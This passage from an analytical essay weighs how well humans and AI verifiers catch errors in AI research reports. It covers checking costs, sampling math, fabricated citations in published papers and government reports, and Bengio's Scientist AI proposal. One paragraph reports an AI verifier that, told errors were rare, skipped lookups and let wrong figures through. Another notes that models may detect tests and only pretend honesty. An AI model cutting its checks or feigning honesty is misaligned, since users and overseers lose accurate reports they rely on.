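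How many errors the students and the verifier share depends on whether they fail for the same reasons, and in round 1 they apparently did not. The students got 56 test sentences wrong and the verifier got 39 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they should have shared about 15, which is close to the 16 they did share.

Tests in other fields also suggest that people and AI often make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot fake images of legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images as one another, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlations between people and each model were only 0.26 to 0.34. Adding a person to an AI verifier may therefore help more than adding a second AI verifier.

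Using several AI systems can still help find errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught both at a low rate. Human readers may be especially useful for noticing what is missing, if they know what should be there.

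Planted errors probably understate the overlap in real reports. The researchers made their errors by editing sentences, so a verifier could still find the right information in the original sources. But when a report repeats a falsehood from a trade publication, a verifier that searches the same web may find the same publication, and so may the person who reads the verifier's evidence. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed a large forecasting contest and found that pairs of forecasters who could see each other's predictions were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common showed no such increase. The teams may not have been random, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a checker should look for evidence before seeing the verifier's.

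Some cases are also hard for both experts and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast cancer screening, where AI struggles with many of the same lesions that radiologists find difficult. According to the paper, reporting standards for medical AI do not require developers to measure this overlap.

*DeepFact*'s students judged evidence in fields they knew and could usually tell strong evidence from weak, so *u* was much higher than *m*. People lose that ability as a subject gets further from what they know. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist judging AI criticisms of a paper accepted three as reasonable while noting each time that they were not an expert in the procedure involved. If a checker accepts every verdict, *u* and *m* are both 100%, and the formula gives the verifier's accuracy with no gain from the human check.

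An opposing argument can partly make up for missing expertise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Questioning a single AI adviser made no significant difference. The researchers also always had one side defend the true statement, but on a question at the edge of knowledge, both sides may fail to think of the true answer.

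The researchers could count the shared errors in *DeepFact* only because they had planted them and knew the answers. On a question that no person has answered, an expert and a verifier who agree may both be wrong, and Audit-then-Score would treat their verdict as settled.

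## The hours a full check takes and what a partial check misses

In the *DeepFact* experiment, Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take roughly 85 hours, or more than two working weeks. At the students' pay of $30 an hour, the check would cost about $2,500, while Google estimates that its agent completes a typical task for one to three dollars.

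That average includes the three later rounds with AI verifiers. On the main test set, the first, unaided pass took about two thirds of the time. If that share held throughout, the first pass alone would take about 17 minutes a claim, or 55 hours for the report.

Averages like these cover a wide range, because a single hard claim can take hours. Suppose that 180 of the 200 claims take ten minutes each and the other 20 take two hours and 40 minutes each. The total is still about 83 hours, but the 20 hard claims take nearly two thirds of it. A checker who gave up on any claim after half an hour would save more than 40 hours but leave all 20 hard claims unresolved.

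Eighty-five hours is probably too high an estimate for many reports. The *DeepFact* software was more likely to select central and doubtful claims, and the experts compared each one with the wider literature and wrote down their reasons. A simpler check, such as finding a quoted figure on a cited page, can take only a minute.

This time estimate is too low for many readers, because the students were specialists in the subjects they checked. In pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that checkers were much slower and less accurate even slightly outside their own field. Checkers also lost concentration after the first several claims of a long session, so someone who rushes through 200 claims in a week will probably catch fewer errors.

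### What a sample catches

Most people will check only part of a report. Scientists already do this when they review one another's papers. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers in computing and found that they checked citations selectively and differed in which ones they skipped. The researchers also read the reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only one conference encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and its guidelines didn't specify how many.

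In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) describes his course at Lehigh University, where he tells students to check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates. For tools that extract information directly from papers, he considers a 25% spot-check sufficient for most research purposes.

A short formula shows what such a check achieves. Let *N* be the number of claims, *e* the share that are wrong, *s* the share the checker examines, and *d* the catch rate. If the checker picks claims at random, then on average

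*errors left = N × e × (1 − s × d)*

As an illustration, suppose a report makes 200 claims, 10% of them wrong, and a checker examines 25% of the claims and catches 60% of the errors among them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of claims in AI-written financial reports could not be verified from their citations. The 10% is the low end of that range, though some of those unverified claims may be true. The 25% is Gogovi's figure, and the 60% is within the range calculated earlier for the unaided students in *DeepFact*.

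The report contains 20 wrong claims. About five of them fall in the sample, the checker catches three, and 17 remain. Examining all 200 claims at the same catch rate would still miss eight of the wrong claims.

The sample is much better at showing that something is wrong. Each wrong claim has a 15% chance of being both examined and recognised (0.25 × 0.6), so the chance of catching at least one of the 20 is

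*1 − (1 − 0.15)²⁰ ≈ 96%*

If the decision depends on a single wrong claim, such as the ferry company's 9% fuel saving, the chance of catching that claim is only 15%.

A checker who corrects the three errors and then uses the report has gained very little. The sample is useful if those errors lead the checker to reject the report or examine the rest of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to halt development of that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could.

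A sample check is less likely to find an error when a report contains fewer of them. If 2% of the claims are wrong, the report has four errors, and the same check has a 48% chance of catching at least one. More than half of such reports would appear clean with all four errors still in them. Gogovi recommends the 25% check for tools with low error rates, where a check is most likely to miss every error. Sampling may be acceptable if isolated errors do little harm, but it is a poor safeguard when one wrong figure could change the decision.

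If a checker who catches 60% of errors examines a sample of 50 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

### Choosing which claims to check

A checker can do much better by starting with the claims the decision depends on. If there are ten, checking them all takes about four hours and raises the chance of catching a fatal error among them from 15% to 60%.

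The recommendation may still be unsafe if it depends on all ten claims being true. With a 10% error rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one claim is wrong before the check, and a 34% chance that the check misses at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

The checker also has to know which ten claims to pick. If the list omits the fatal claim three times in ten, the chance of catching it falls to 42%. Familiar claims are especially easy to leave off the list. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 that reported little addiction among hospital patients given narcotics. Other papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

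Errors can also come in groups, for example when an agent misreads one study and repeats the mistake in 20 sentences. If all 20 are in one of the report's four equal sections and the checker reads only one section closely, they still catch three errors on average, but the chance of catching any falls from 96% to about 25%, because the other three sections contain none of these errors.

Spreading the sample across the report almost guarantees that it will include some of the 20 sentences. However, a checker who doesn't notice the misreading in one sentence may not notice it in the others either. If the checker would notice it in all of them or in none, the chance of a warning is 60%, the same as for a single claim. But a checker who traces one error back to the misread study can correct all 20.

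Omissions don't fit the formula, because a checker can't sample a sentence that isn't there. If the report leaves out *M* important facts, the total number of faults left is

*N × e × (1 − s × d) + M*

Even a perfect check of every sentence leaves *M* unchanged. The ferry company could spend the full 85 hours checking its report and still not learn about the three trials in which the fuel saving disappeared. A new search would take additional time.

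### When checking costs more than the report saves

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, claims that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, but AI models can't determine whether a statement is true and don't show how they reached it. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis and adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

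*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj gives no measurements of lawyers' time. It argues that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and expert witnesses, and that editing even a mediocre first draft is quicker than writing from scratch. A lawyer replied in the comments that junior colleagues don't invent cases, and that confirming a case doesn't exist can take a long time.

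Measurements from other professions suggest that the paradox holds for some systems and tasks but not for others. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, collected tasks from 44 occupations. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. The study assumes that an expert who rejects the attempt does the whole task again. If *H* is the time to do the task, *R* the review time, *M* the AI's working time and *w* the chance that its attempt is good enough, then

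*expected time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H*

GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time. If *w* is set to that rate, people using GPT-4o would work at 0.87 times their normal speed. With GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would work at 1.12 times their normal speed. The AI saves time when *w* exceeds (*M* + *R*) / *H*, which is about 28% for a model as fast as GPT-5.

Much better models raise *w* but don't remove the need for review. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review alone takes 27% of the time an expert needs for the whole task. Even if every draft were perfect, people who reviewed each one could work at most about 3.6 times as fast as they would without the model.

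These figures are limited because the review times come from people grading the work, and the calculation assumes that these graders catch every error. The calculation also treats every draft that loses to the expert's as useless, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker.

A small field test is some evidence against the strong form of the paradox. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) timed the work on six reports about damaged medical devices, three written with AI help and three without. Final review took twice as long for the AI-assisted reports, but total time was 30% lower.

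A 200-claim AI research report that takes 85 hours to check saves time only if an expert would have needed longer than that to research and write it. A full check may therefore be worthwhile for a large literature review but not for a report an expert could produce in a week. Many users will be tempted to check less so that the AI still saves them time.

Lijo calculates when the time saved this way isn't worth the added errors. In an earlier experiment, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on a task and got it right 84.5% of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60.0% of the time. Using the AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 wrong answers, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix (11.5 / 0.245), and a mistaken pension reform would take far longer.

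### What happened to code review

Software companies have already faced large amounts of AI output that people are supposed to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before the company adopts it.

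Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

People still did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. In the sampling formula, *s* fell because *N* grew faster than the reviewers' capacity.

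The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the AI reviewers made up for the missing human checks, or that the code needed less checking. He et al. caution that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals, so the data rule out only a sudden drop in quality. People also find some software faults by running the code, and developers can undo a bad change. Neither safeguard is available once someone has made an irreversible decision based on a research report.

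This was one company with generous AI budgets, but Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. Some developers have given up human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM that forbid people to review code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies in general will be under pressure to use AI work unchecked as the work gets cheaper and expert checking stays scarce.

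### Cheap AI verifiers

AI can do the checking too. *DeepFact*'s verifier cost $1.16 a claim with GPT-4.1, so it could check all 200 claims for about $230, raising *s* from 25% to 100%. The verifier caught about 75% of unsupported claims, more than the 60% assumed for a person.

In the example report, the verifier would flag 15 of the 20 wrong claims. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of supported claims, which would add 21 false alarms. An expert would then have to judge 36 claims. At 25 minutes each, that would take about 15 hours, though probably less because the verifier supplies its evidence. If the expert accepts 80% of the correct objections, as the students in *DeepFact* did when they had been wrong, the expert would catch 12 errors and eight would remain.

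| Way of checking the example report | Expert hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of the claims, one pass | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Every claim, one pass | 55 | 12 | 8 |
| AI verifier on every claim, expert judges its flags | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Every claim, plus three rounds of judging verifiers' objections | 85 | 18 | 2 |

Using the verifier takes about as much expert time as checking a random sample but catches four times as many errors. It raises the chance of catching a single fatal error from 15% to 60%. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4.1.

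AI can also help people notice which claims need checking. In *FactReview* (2026), people reading papers in their own research area listed 68.3% of the claims that a later, pooled review identified, so a person who believes they have checked a whole paper may have missed about a third of its claims. An AI system listed 88.1%, at a cost of $3.20 a paper.

False alarms become a bigger problem as reports improve. If only two of the 200 claims are wrong, the same verifier will flag one or two of them along with about 23 correct claims. An expert who finds that only one flag in 16 is right may stop taking the flags seriously.

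An AI verifier may also skip checks to save effort. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate of 30%, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and let nine wrong figures through. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so all nine misses came from a lower *s*. Developers could prevent this by having ordinary software require a lookup for every claim.

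More lookups won't help with errors that the verifier shares with the report. Suppose five of the 20 wrong claims come from misleading sources that the verifier also trusts, and the verifier catches 75% of the rest. After the expert's review, nine errors are caught and 11 remain. Running the same verifier again on the same sources would still miss those five.

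## What readers do with cited reports, and what happened when nobody checked

A checkable report protects people only if somebody checks it. In the earlier example with invented figures, people stopped about half of the bad answers by examining 80% of them. If they examined only 25% and everything else stayed the same, they would stop about 16% of the bad answers.

### What people say and what they click

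Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched census data on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. One open question asked whether people check results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes.

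The 75% is a share of the people who answered the question, about as many as the 950 or so, out of 1,503, who said they used generative AI. It also includes people who check only sometimes. Only 117 people (13%) said they always check, while 250 gave a general "yes" that doesn't specify how often.

People also meant different things by checking. About a quarter compared the output with other sources, usually through a search engine, and some of them opened the links in the answer. Others read through the answer for anything odd. Ninety-nine people (11%) said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. As Kelley and colleagues point out, this habit fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. One person who didn't check said the point of using AI was to be quick, and checking was an extra step.

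*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) measured how often people hovered over references in AI answers, which on many systems opens a preview, and how often they clicked on them. Twelve undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked, for example, why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers told the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy but gave them no instructions about references.

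ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5.

Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, and the paper doesn't make clear whether its percentages are of answers or of individual references. The students may have already known some of the answers, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But unlike ordinary readers, they were told to judge accuracy.

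The survey and the experiment can both be right because the survey counts people who ever check answers, while the experiment measures how often people inspect references. If 75% of people each check one answer in ten, together they check 7.5% of all answers. Some checks also don't involve references, such as typing a claim into a search engine. Some respondents probably said they check answers because they wish they did.

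In a much larger study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of ordinary web browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install monitoring software. In March 2025, about 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that appears above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits, compared with 16%.

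The 1% is probably a slight undercount, because the researchers looked only at each person's next step and at the first three cited sources. They also collected the summaries in April, and some may have changed by then. People may also have checked a summary by clicking an ordinary result or running a new search. Many searches, such as one for the year a film came out, don't need checking.

Someone who waits 20 minutes for a report on pension reform has more at stake and may check more, but none of these studies observed such readers, so we know little about their habits. They also have far more to check. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words from an AI research assistant and found that a typical one had about 75 citations. A reader who checked two and found both sound would know very little about the other 73.

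### Researchers and peer reviewers

Researchers have more practice at checking sources than the public, but many also admit to skipping it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature review tool that makes users approve the AI's work at several points before it continues. Sixty-three students, researchers and industry professionals tried it for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

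Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept the output unchecked. That goes somewhat beyond what the question asked, because a person can trust a summary and still check it before publishing. The participants were a convenience sample, and none completed a full review. Still, the result is a warning about compulsory approval steps, because a user who already trusts the report can click "approve" without reading the sources.

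*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 30 of whom answered as reviewers. Of those 30, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, even if the sample were random. The 23 may also include people who check a few references. Still, reviewers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

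Authors don't reliably check citations either. In the same survey, 39 of 94 respondents said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cite papers an AI suggested without reading them. Yet 91.5% of respondents held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations. A reviewer who thinks this way may assume the author has checked citations when the author has relied on the AI.

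When they come across a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents said they would either look into it privately or ignore it. A reviewer who confirms that a reference is fake but tells nobody does not protect other readers.

Fang and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of people who had reviewing experience and were authors at major 2026 conferences on AI or human–computer interaction. They invited about 6,500 people and received 203 valid responses, or about 3%. People who care about citations were probably more likely to reply, and if so, ordinary practice is worse than the answers suggest.

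Reviewers said they put more effort into checking citations about methods and comparisons than citations that give background. In the interviews, some said they skip background passages if the argument sounds reasonable. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it means false claims that sound right can go unchecked.

Lack of time was the most common difficulty, reported by 178 of the 203 reviewers. But 128 also had trouble finding the passage that was supposed to support a claim, 88 struggled with unfamiliar subjects, and 82 couldn't get access to some of the cited papers, which more time would not fix. An agent could make passages much easier to find by quoting the relevant lines beside each citation, and 72 reviewers asked for this kind of help.

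### Invalid references in published papers

Xu and colleagues also counted the invalid references that got past authors and reviewers. Their software checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight AI and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530 citations whose titles it could not match to a known work. A team of 16 then spent about a month looking these up by hand.

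More than half of the flagged citations were valid, and another 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites. The remaining 739 were invalid: the team could not trace 603 to any existing work, and 136 had serious errors in their details. The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

AI can't be responsible for all of these invalid citations. An average of 0.89% of papers contained one from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, or about 235 of that year's 14,607 papers. At the old rate, there would have been about 130. AI may account for much of the difference, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. People also copy one another's mistakes. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

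The best-known case comes from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference whose review committees Leike used as evidence that people can evaluate research. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and reported 100 fabricated citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues). Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In January 2026, a month after the conference, Goldman's *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* quoted a statement from the conference's board that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations.

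In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations from 53 papers. Sixty-six had nothing in common with any real work, and 27 mixed real details with false ones. Four gave a real identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it would have found a working page. Two were unfinished templates, one of which named the author as "Firstname Lastname".

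The citations probably escaped notice because nobody looked them up. Searching for the titles would have exposed most of the 66 that were completely invented, and anyone who read the reference list carefully would have noticed the placeholder "Firstname Lastname". Ansari argues instead that the citations escaped notice because every one was misleading in more than one way, but the study's method guaranteed that result by assigning each citation both a main fault and a secondary one.

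The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that it needed to do much more work to determine the implications. The first point is fair, since most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated citations, and a fabricated citation in the background section doesn't make a sound experiment unsound. But readers can't use that citation to confirm the claim it is meant to support.

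ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found the same problem in 2026 before it published the papers. Reviewers spotted non-existent references in many submissions, and the organisers rejected those submissions. During final checks of the accepted papers, software flagged possible problems and senior researchers confirmed them by hand. The organisers then withdrew their acceptance of more than 100 papers that cited non-existent work.

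ACL's reviewers therefore caught some fabricated references. The NeurIPS list couldn't show whether its reviewers did the same, because it covers only accepted papers. But ACL's reviewers also missed fabricated references in more than 100 papers, which the software then found. NeurIPS, by contrast, makes authors responsible for verifying citations, at least in its 2026 guidelines for reviewing papers on evaluations and datasets (NeurIPS (2026)). Most researchers already thought this was the authors' responsibility.

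### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Deloitte was responsible for checking its work before delivery, and the department could have checked it again before publication in July 2025.

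The published report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, identified the errors. The *Australian Financial Review* published academics' concerns on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

Officials then had to ask Deloitte what had happened. On 27 August, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded the firm a journalist's questions about the report's legal citations, according to emails the department later released. The Department of Finance also wrote to ask for an explanation. In September, Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had introduced errors into some of the citations. It issued a corrected report that month and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

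Ansari puts the refund at A$98,000, while iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts it at $290,000 out of $440,000. The $290,000 figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it is the value of the whole contract in US dollars.

The government's page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and says the department has begun work on the urgent actions the review identified. The false references don't show that those actions were mistaken. But the review concerned a system that penalises people under the law, and its legal evidence included a quotation that no judge had written.

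### Other government documents and a court case

Similar errors have appeared in other official documents, including a White House report published before Deloitte's. The table draws on iAfrica, George's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) and, for the last row, Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | How far it had gone |
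|---|---|---|---|
| White House "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, 2025 | Non-existent studies and wrong authors and journals | Journalists | Published, then replaced within hours |
| Deloitte's 526-page health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Fake citations | The Independent, a news outlet | Delivered, then corrected |
| Threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university | Published, then partly corrected |
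| South Africa's draft national AI policy, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources did not exist | Journalists and a civil rights group | Open for public comment, then withdrawn |
| US health department's teen pregnancy policy, 2026 | Citations that did not exist | A federal judge | Already adopted |

South Africa's public consultation served as a late check because outsiders read the draft while the government could still withdraw it, which it did in April 2026. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Maruccia (2026) reports in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations* that Malatsi also promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

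The US health department's case is more serious because the false citations supported a policy it had already adopted. A non-existent source doesn't by itself prove that AI wrote the document. The evidence of AI use is stronger for the White House report because some of its web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT.

Outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, as they did in Australia. Internal checks may still catch other errors. When a department's own staff find a fake reference in a draft, they usually delete it and the public never hears about it, so the known cases are the ones in which internal checks failed.

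Courts have an additional safeguard, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for faults in what a lawyer files, but problems still reach them. In November 2026, the US Justice Department's ethics watchdog found that two of the department's lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by misusing AI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. The lawyers should have checked what the AI produced. One of them also made false statements to a court about the matter. The case for human checking does not allow for that, because it assumes that the person between the AI and the decision is at least trying to keep errors out.

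### Why the known failures are mostly fake references

A list of failures can't show how often cited reports fail, because nobody knows how many similar reports were properly checked or how many errors remain undiscovered. Large audits give a better estimate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. It also found that moderators of preprint sites and journals catch only a fraction of them. But it covers research papers, many written largely by people, so it doesn't give a failure rate for AI reports either.

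The cases are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. Audits of AI reports find unsupported citations far more often than fabricated ones, but fabricated ones are easier to prove. Anyone can search for a paper and find that it doesn't exist, and the result is hard to dispute. Someone has to read a real paper to show that it doesn't support a claim, and may have to argue about what it means. GPTZero's tool tests only whether a reference exists and has the right details, and Ansari acknowledges that the NeurIPS data would miss a correct reference whose content the authors misrepresented.

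Which errors become public also depends on who looks for them. Journalists and academics concentrate on prominent documents. GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in finding false citations, was the company warning about them when *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described hallucinations in another consultancy's work. Nobody outside the ferry company would read its report on hull coatings. If the company repainted its fleet because of a misreported trial, the mistake might show up only as a higher fuel bill than it expected.

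*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, October 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to a major AI conference that contained obvious signs of unfinished work. Some included notes saying that the results were placeholders which the authors should replace with real measurements. Shah cautions that these notes don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. If the authors had deleted the notes and kept the numbers, a reviewer would have seen an ordinary table of results.

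## Arguments about honest answers that nobody can check

Expert checkers miss many errors in long reports, and most readers check little. If a system were certain to be honest, perhaps nobody would need to check it. If a future oracle always says what it believes, and someone asks it a question whose answer nobody can check before acting, that person's safety depends on how much honesty guarantees.

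### What honesty leaves out

An honest answer is one the system believes. It may still be false or leave out something the person needs for their decision, and the person may misunderstand it.

Suppose a town council asks an oracle how many people a footbridge can hold during a festival. The oracle answers "400", which is what it believes. The answer is honest but inaccurate, because the oracle worked from the original drawings and the builders used thinner steel, so the bridge can hold only 250.

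Now suppose the steel matches the drawings, and the bridge can hold 400 people who stand still. If they walk in step, it will sway dangerously. The oracle's analysis did not cover how the crowd would move, so its answer is honest and accurate but incomplete.

The council could also misread a good answer. The oracle might have meant 400 people spread along the whole bridge, but the council lets 400 gather at one end to watch the fireworks. A perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases.

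In A. D. Godley's 1920 translation of the *Histories*, the Greek historian Herodotus describes how Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, made the last mistake. Croesus tested several oracles before relying on one. On an agreed day, his messengers asked each oracle what Croesus was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. The priestess at Delphi described the smell of both animals, with bronze above and below them.

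Croesus then asked the oracle at Delphi whether he should attack Persia. The oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire.

The first question was a fair test because Croesus knew what was in the pot. Delphi's correct answer was evidence that it could discover hidden facts, but it didn't show whether he would understand a forecast. The second answer was accurate, but he could check his reading of it only by fighting the war.

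Users also can't observe honesty directly, because they see an answer but not the belief behind it. The same false statement could be an honest mistake or a lie. AI researchers call getting a model to report what it believes "eliciting latent knowledge", and nobody has fully solved it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026 that current AI systems are likely to know when people are testing them, and that a system that seems honest may be "just pretending". People therefore need a reason to trust an oracle's honesty beyond its behavior in tests.

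### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio hopes to supply that reason through training. Today's language models learn to continue human text, and developers then train them to give answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training directly targets truth. The first can teach a model to repeat popular errors, and the second to flatter.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an alternative that they call Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to estimate how probable an answer is. In simplified notation, the probability of answer *y* to question *x*, given data *D*, is

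*P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, t) × P(t | D)*

The sum includes every theory *t*, with more weight on theories that are simple and explain the data well. Suppose two theories of the footbridge fit the data equally well. One gives a 99% chance that the bridge can hold 400 people, and the other gives 51%. The system should answer 75%, whereas a less careful system might pick the first theory and sound certain.

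Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which estimates the chance of rain but has no preference about whether it rains. In the interview, Bengio calls such predictors "safe oracles".

LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the idea, set out a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). This version would first turn most of the training text into records of who said what. For example, the system would learn as a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis and probably give it almost no chance of being true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts from the start. A user could then ask whether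 a claim is true and get the system's estimate of how likely it is, rather than a prediction of what people would say about it.

Training would also never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. A system rewarded in training when its forecasts came true might learn to make the world more predictable, or to give self-fulfilling forecasts.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" here means that its answers would raise the risk of some chosen harm above a set limit, even after a safety filter had screened them. The bound is

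*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

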